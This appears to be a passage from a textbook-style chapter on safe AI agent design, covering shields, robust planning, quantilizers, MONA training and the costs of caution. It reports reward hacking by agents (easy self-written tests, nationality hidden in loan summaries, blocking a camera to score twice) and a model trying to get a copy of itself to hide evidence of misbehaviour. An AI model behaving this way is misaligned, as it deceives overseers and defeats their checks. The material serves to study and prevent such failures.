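The guarantee holds only if the drone can observe its distance and charge, it starts in a safe state, and the model includes every possible outcome. If a storm raises consumption to 3 units per kilometre, the shield still lets the drone fly 2 km out, where it has 4 units left and needs 6 to return. The first kilometre had already used more charge than the model allowed, so an agent that checks for such discrepancies could have turned back then, with 7 units left and only 3 needed.

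Building a shield also becomes harder as the environment grows. A system with 20 variables, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ states. Designers can reduce this number by modelling only the variables that affect safety, but they must know which ones those are. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) discuss similar restrictions on agents, such as a safe operating range for a data centre or a rule against permanently deleting files. They consider these sensible precautions, but only in well-understood environments with few ways to bring about any given result. An agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with a blank one.

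A program may fail to find a safe action because it ran out of time or because none exists. If it ran out of time, it can default to the safe continuation that justified its last action, much as Li and Huang's poker program falls back on its blueprint.

If no safe action exists, the agent has to limit the damage. Suppose a fault leaves the drone 3 km from base with 4 units of charge. If calm air and a headwind are equally likely on each kilometre, the drone will get home half the time. A crash costs €2,000, so trying to return would cost €1,000 on average. An emergency landing costs €200, so the drone should land. If there is time, the agent should tell a person that none of its options is safe before it acts.

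### Planning for the least favourable model

A shield prevents disasters but doesn't choose among the actions it allows. *Worst-case planning*, also called robust planning, chooses the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff over a set of possible models. If V(π, m) is the expected payoff of strategy π under model m, and M is the set of models, the agent chooses π to

maximise the minimum of V(π, m), over all m in M.

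In a problem with many steps, the designer can give a range for each probability instead of an exact value. The agent then uses backward induction, evaluating each action with the least favourable probabilities in those ranges. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the agent's average payoff is at least the amount it calculates.

Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic if the agent assumes the worst at every step separately. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 1% to 5% chance of failure. If every step has the higher risk, the plan succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). But if the designer knows that at most two steps can have the higher risk, the worst case is about 83% (0.95² × 0.99⁸). An agent that ignores this limit would prefer an alternative known to succeed 70% of the time. In general, accounting for such links between steps makes the best strategy much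 harder to compute.

The result also depends on which models the designer includes. A narrow set may leave out the true one, as Anna's did when her payoff table had a wrong entry. With a very broad set, every plan may have the same terrible worst case, so the agent has no basis for choosing.

Ben-Haim describes a way to make a single choice without fixing the size of the set. The agent states the payoff it needs, then picks the option that can tolerate the largest error and still provide it. An option's tolerance is

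(estimated payoff − required payoff) / typical error.

Suppose action A has an estimated payoff of 10 with a typical error of 4, and action B has an estimated payoff of 8 with a typical error of 1. If the agent needs a payoff of at least 6, A's estimate can be too high by 1 typical error and B's by 2, so the agent should choose B. If it needs at least 7.5, the margins are about 0.63 typical errors for A and 0.5 for B, so it should choose A. This method is a form of satisficing, and as in Simon's version, the choice depends on the payoff the agent sets as good enough.

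The same approach can apply to goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests training agents with such robust criteria when they may have misunderstood what their designers want. The designers still have to describe the set of goals the agent might be meant to pursue.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Another protection is to make the agent's choices resemble those of people the designer trusts. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The agent starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as those experienced workers would choose. It ranks the plans by estimated payoff, then picks one at random from the top fraction q.

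A quantilizer picks any given plan at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times as large. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the workers' plans causes €50,000 of damage that the score doesn't count, and these plans happen to get the highest scores. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100:

| Fraction q | Average score | Chance of a harmful plan | Expected damage |
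|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the workers) | 50 | 0.1% | €50 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1% | €500 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 10% | €5,000 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 100% | €50,000 |

Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 raises the score by 45 points and the expected damage by €450. Reducing it further to 0.001 adds only 5 points to the score but €49,500 to the expected damage.

Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of limit, because it can only choose from the n sampled plans. If the samples come from a trusted distribution, the chosen plan's expected harm is at most n times that of the distribution. Khalaf and colleagues' method of limiting n is therefore closely related to choosing q.

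The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. Records of human work are one source, but copying a person's actions may not be safe for a program that works a thousand times as fast.

Quantilizers also give weaker protection against harm when they choose repeatedly. Suppose a sequence of ten actions does harm, and the agent applies q = 0.1 to each action separately. Each action can be up to ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the whole sequence can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. The designer can avoid this by applying q once to complete plans, but then needs a trusted distribution over them.

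*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on how the score can be wrong. The guarantee holds if the score can understate a plan's true value by only a limited amount. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, copying the demonstrations is the only method with a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, when the real aim was to keep moving forward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent leaned over and fell. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the ordinary agent on all three tasks. They did substantially better than simply copying the demonstrations only on the hopping task, where the theory gives no guarantee, and somewhat worse on the other two. In the abstract,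 Carey reports that quantilization beat the baselines on these tasks, which is more favourable than the results in the paper.

### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent can also hack its reward through a series of steps that each look acceptable. *Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, is a training method that Farquhar and colleagues designed to prevent this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to maximise the sum of its current and future rewards. With MONA, it learns to maximise only

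reward for the current step + the overseer's approval of that step.

The overseer, who may be a person or another program, judges how useful the step is likely to be later, without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only from steps the overseer considers useful.

Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. It gets 0.9 for any set of correct tests. Its code then gets 1.0 if the tests are very easy and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training favours easy tests, because 0.9 + 1.0 is more than 0.9 + 0.6. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent has no incentive to write easy tests. If the overseer also approved of thorough tests, the agent would have a reason to write them.

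Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it does have an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for example by misleading the overseer. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so the agent could still follow harmful plans it learned elsewhere.

MONA was tested in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code. With ordinary training, the model wrote easy tests and got a high measured reward, but its code did poorly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

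In the second, the same language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described one Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but was more critical of the same finances when the researchers changed her nationality to English. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

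In the third, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, uses the results that Farquhar and colleagues released for this environment and adds small experiments in which a trained classifier replaces the exact approval:

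| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. The lack of hacking is weak evidence, because an agent that rarely completes the task may also have had too little training to learn the hack.

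Exact approval is unrealistic, since a real overseer can't know the best course of action in advance. Farquhar and colleagues found that even fairly inaccurate approval could work on the grid if the agent optimised over a few steps instead of one. But in the loan task, hacking came back when the approval depended on outcomes. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and scored the summary by the copy's result, and the agent learned to pass the nationality to the copy.

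MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

### What caution costs

A common objection is that these protections make agents too cautious to be useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises this objection to methods such as quantilizers. Because they limit an agent's planning even where its goal is correct, the paper predicts a significant loss of performance and doesn't consider the protection worth it. It is more favourable to MONA, which limits only how far ahead the training rewards reach.

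MONA can also make an agent less likely to learn good but surprising actions. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because the overseer wouldn't have approved of it. This would be a loss in Go, where winning is exactly what the designer wants. When the score may be wrong, a surprising plan could be a real improvement or could exploit an error in the score, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

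The measured loss in performance from a protection can therefore be misleading. In the coding task, agents trained with MONA earned less of the training reward but wrote better code, as judged by the separate tests. Designers need a measure of success that the agent wasn't trained on, or they will count every hack that a protection prevents as a loss.

When a protection does lower an agent's payoff, whether it is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose it lowers the payoff of every task by 5 and removes a 1 in 1,000 risk per task of a serious accident. If the accident would lower the payoff by 10,000, the protection is worthwhile because it prevents an average loss of 10 per task. It isn't worthwhile for an accident that would lower the payoff by 1,000, since the average loss prevented is then only 1.

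Farquhar and colleagues applied similar reasoning in January 2025, when they advised against using MONA for the systems of that time. They judged that developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, so better monitoring should come first. METR's report partly supports this, describing GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as fairly easy to see. But OpenAI told METR of cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if later models seem to misbehave much less, they may only have become better at avoiding detection.

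A designer can reduce how much caution slows an agent by applying the strictest checks only to actions the agent can't undo. A coding agent could freely edit a test copy of a program and need approval only to publish it or delete the original. This keeps most of its work fast, but the designer must be able to recognise which actions are irreversible. If the test copy sends an email, for example, the agent can't take it back.
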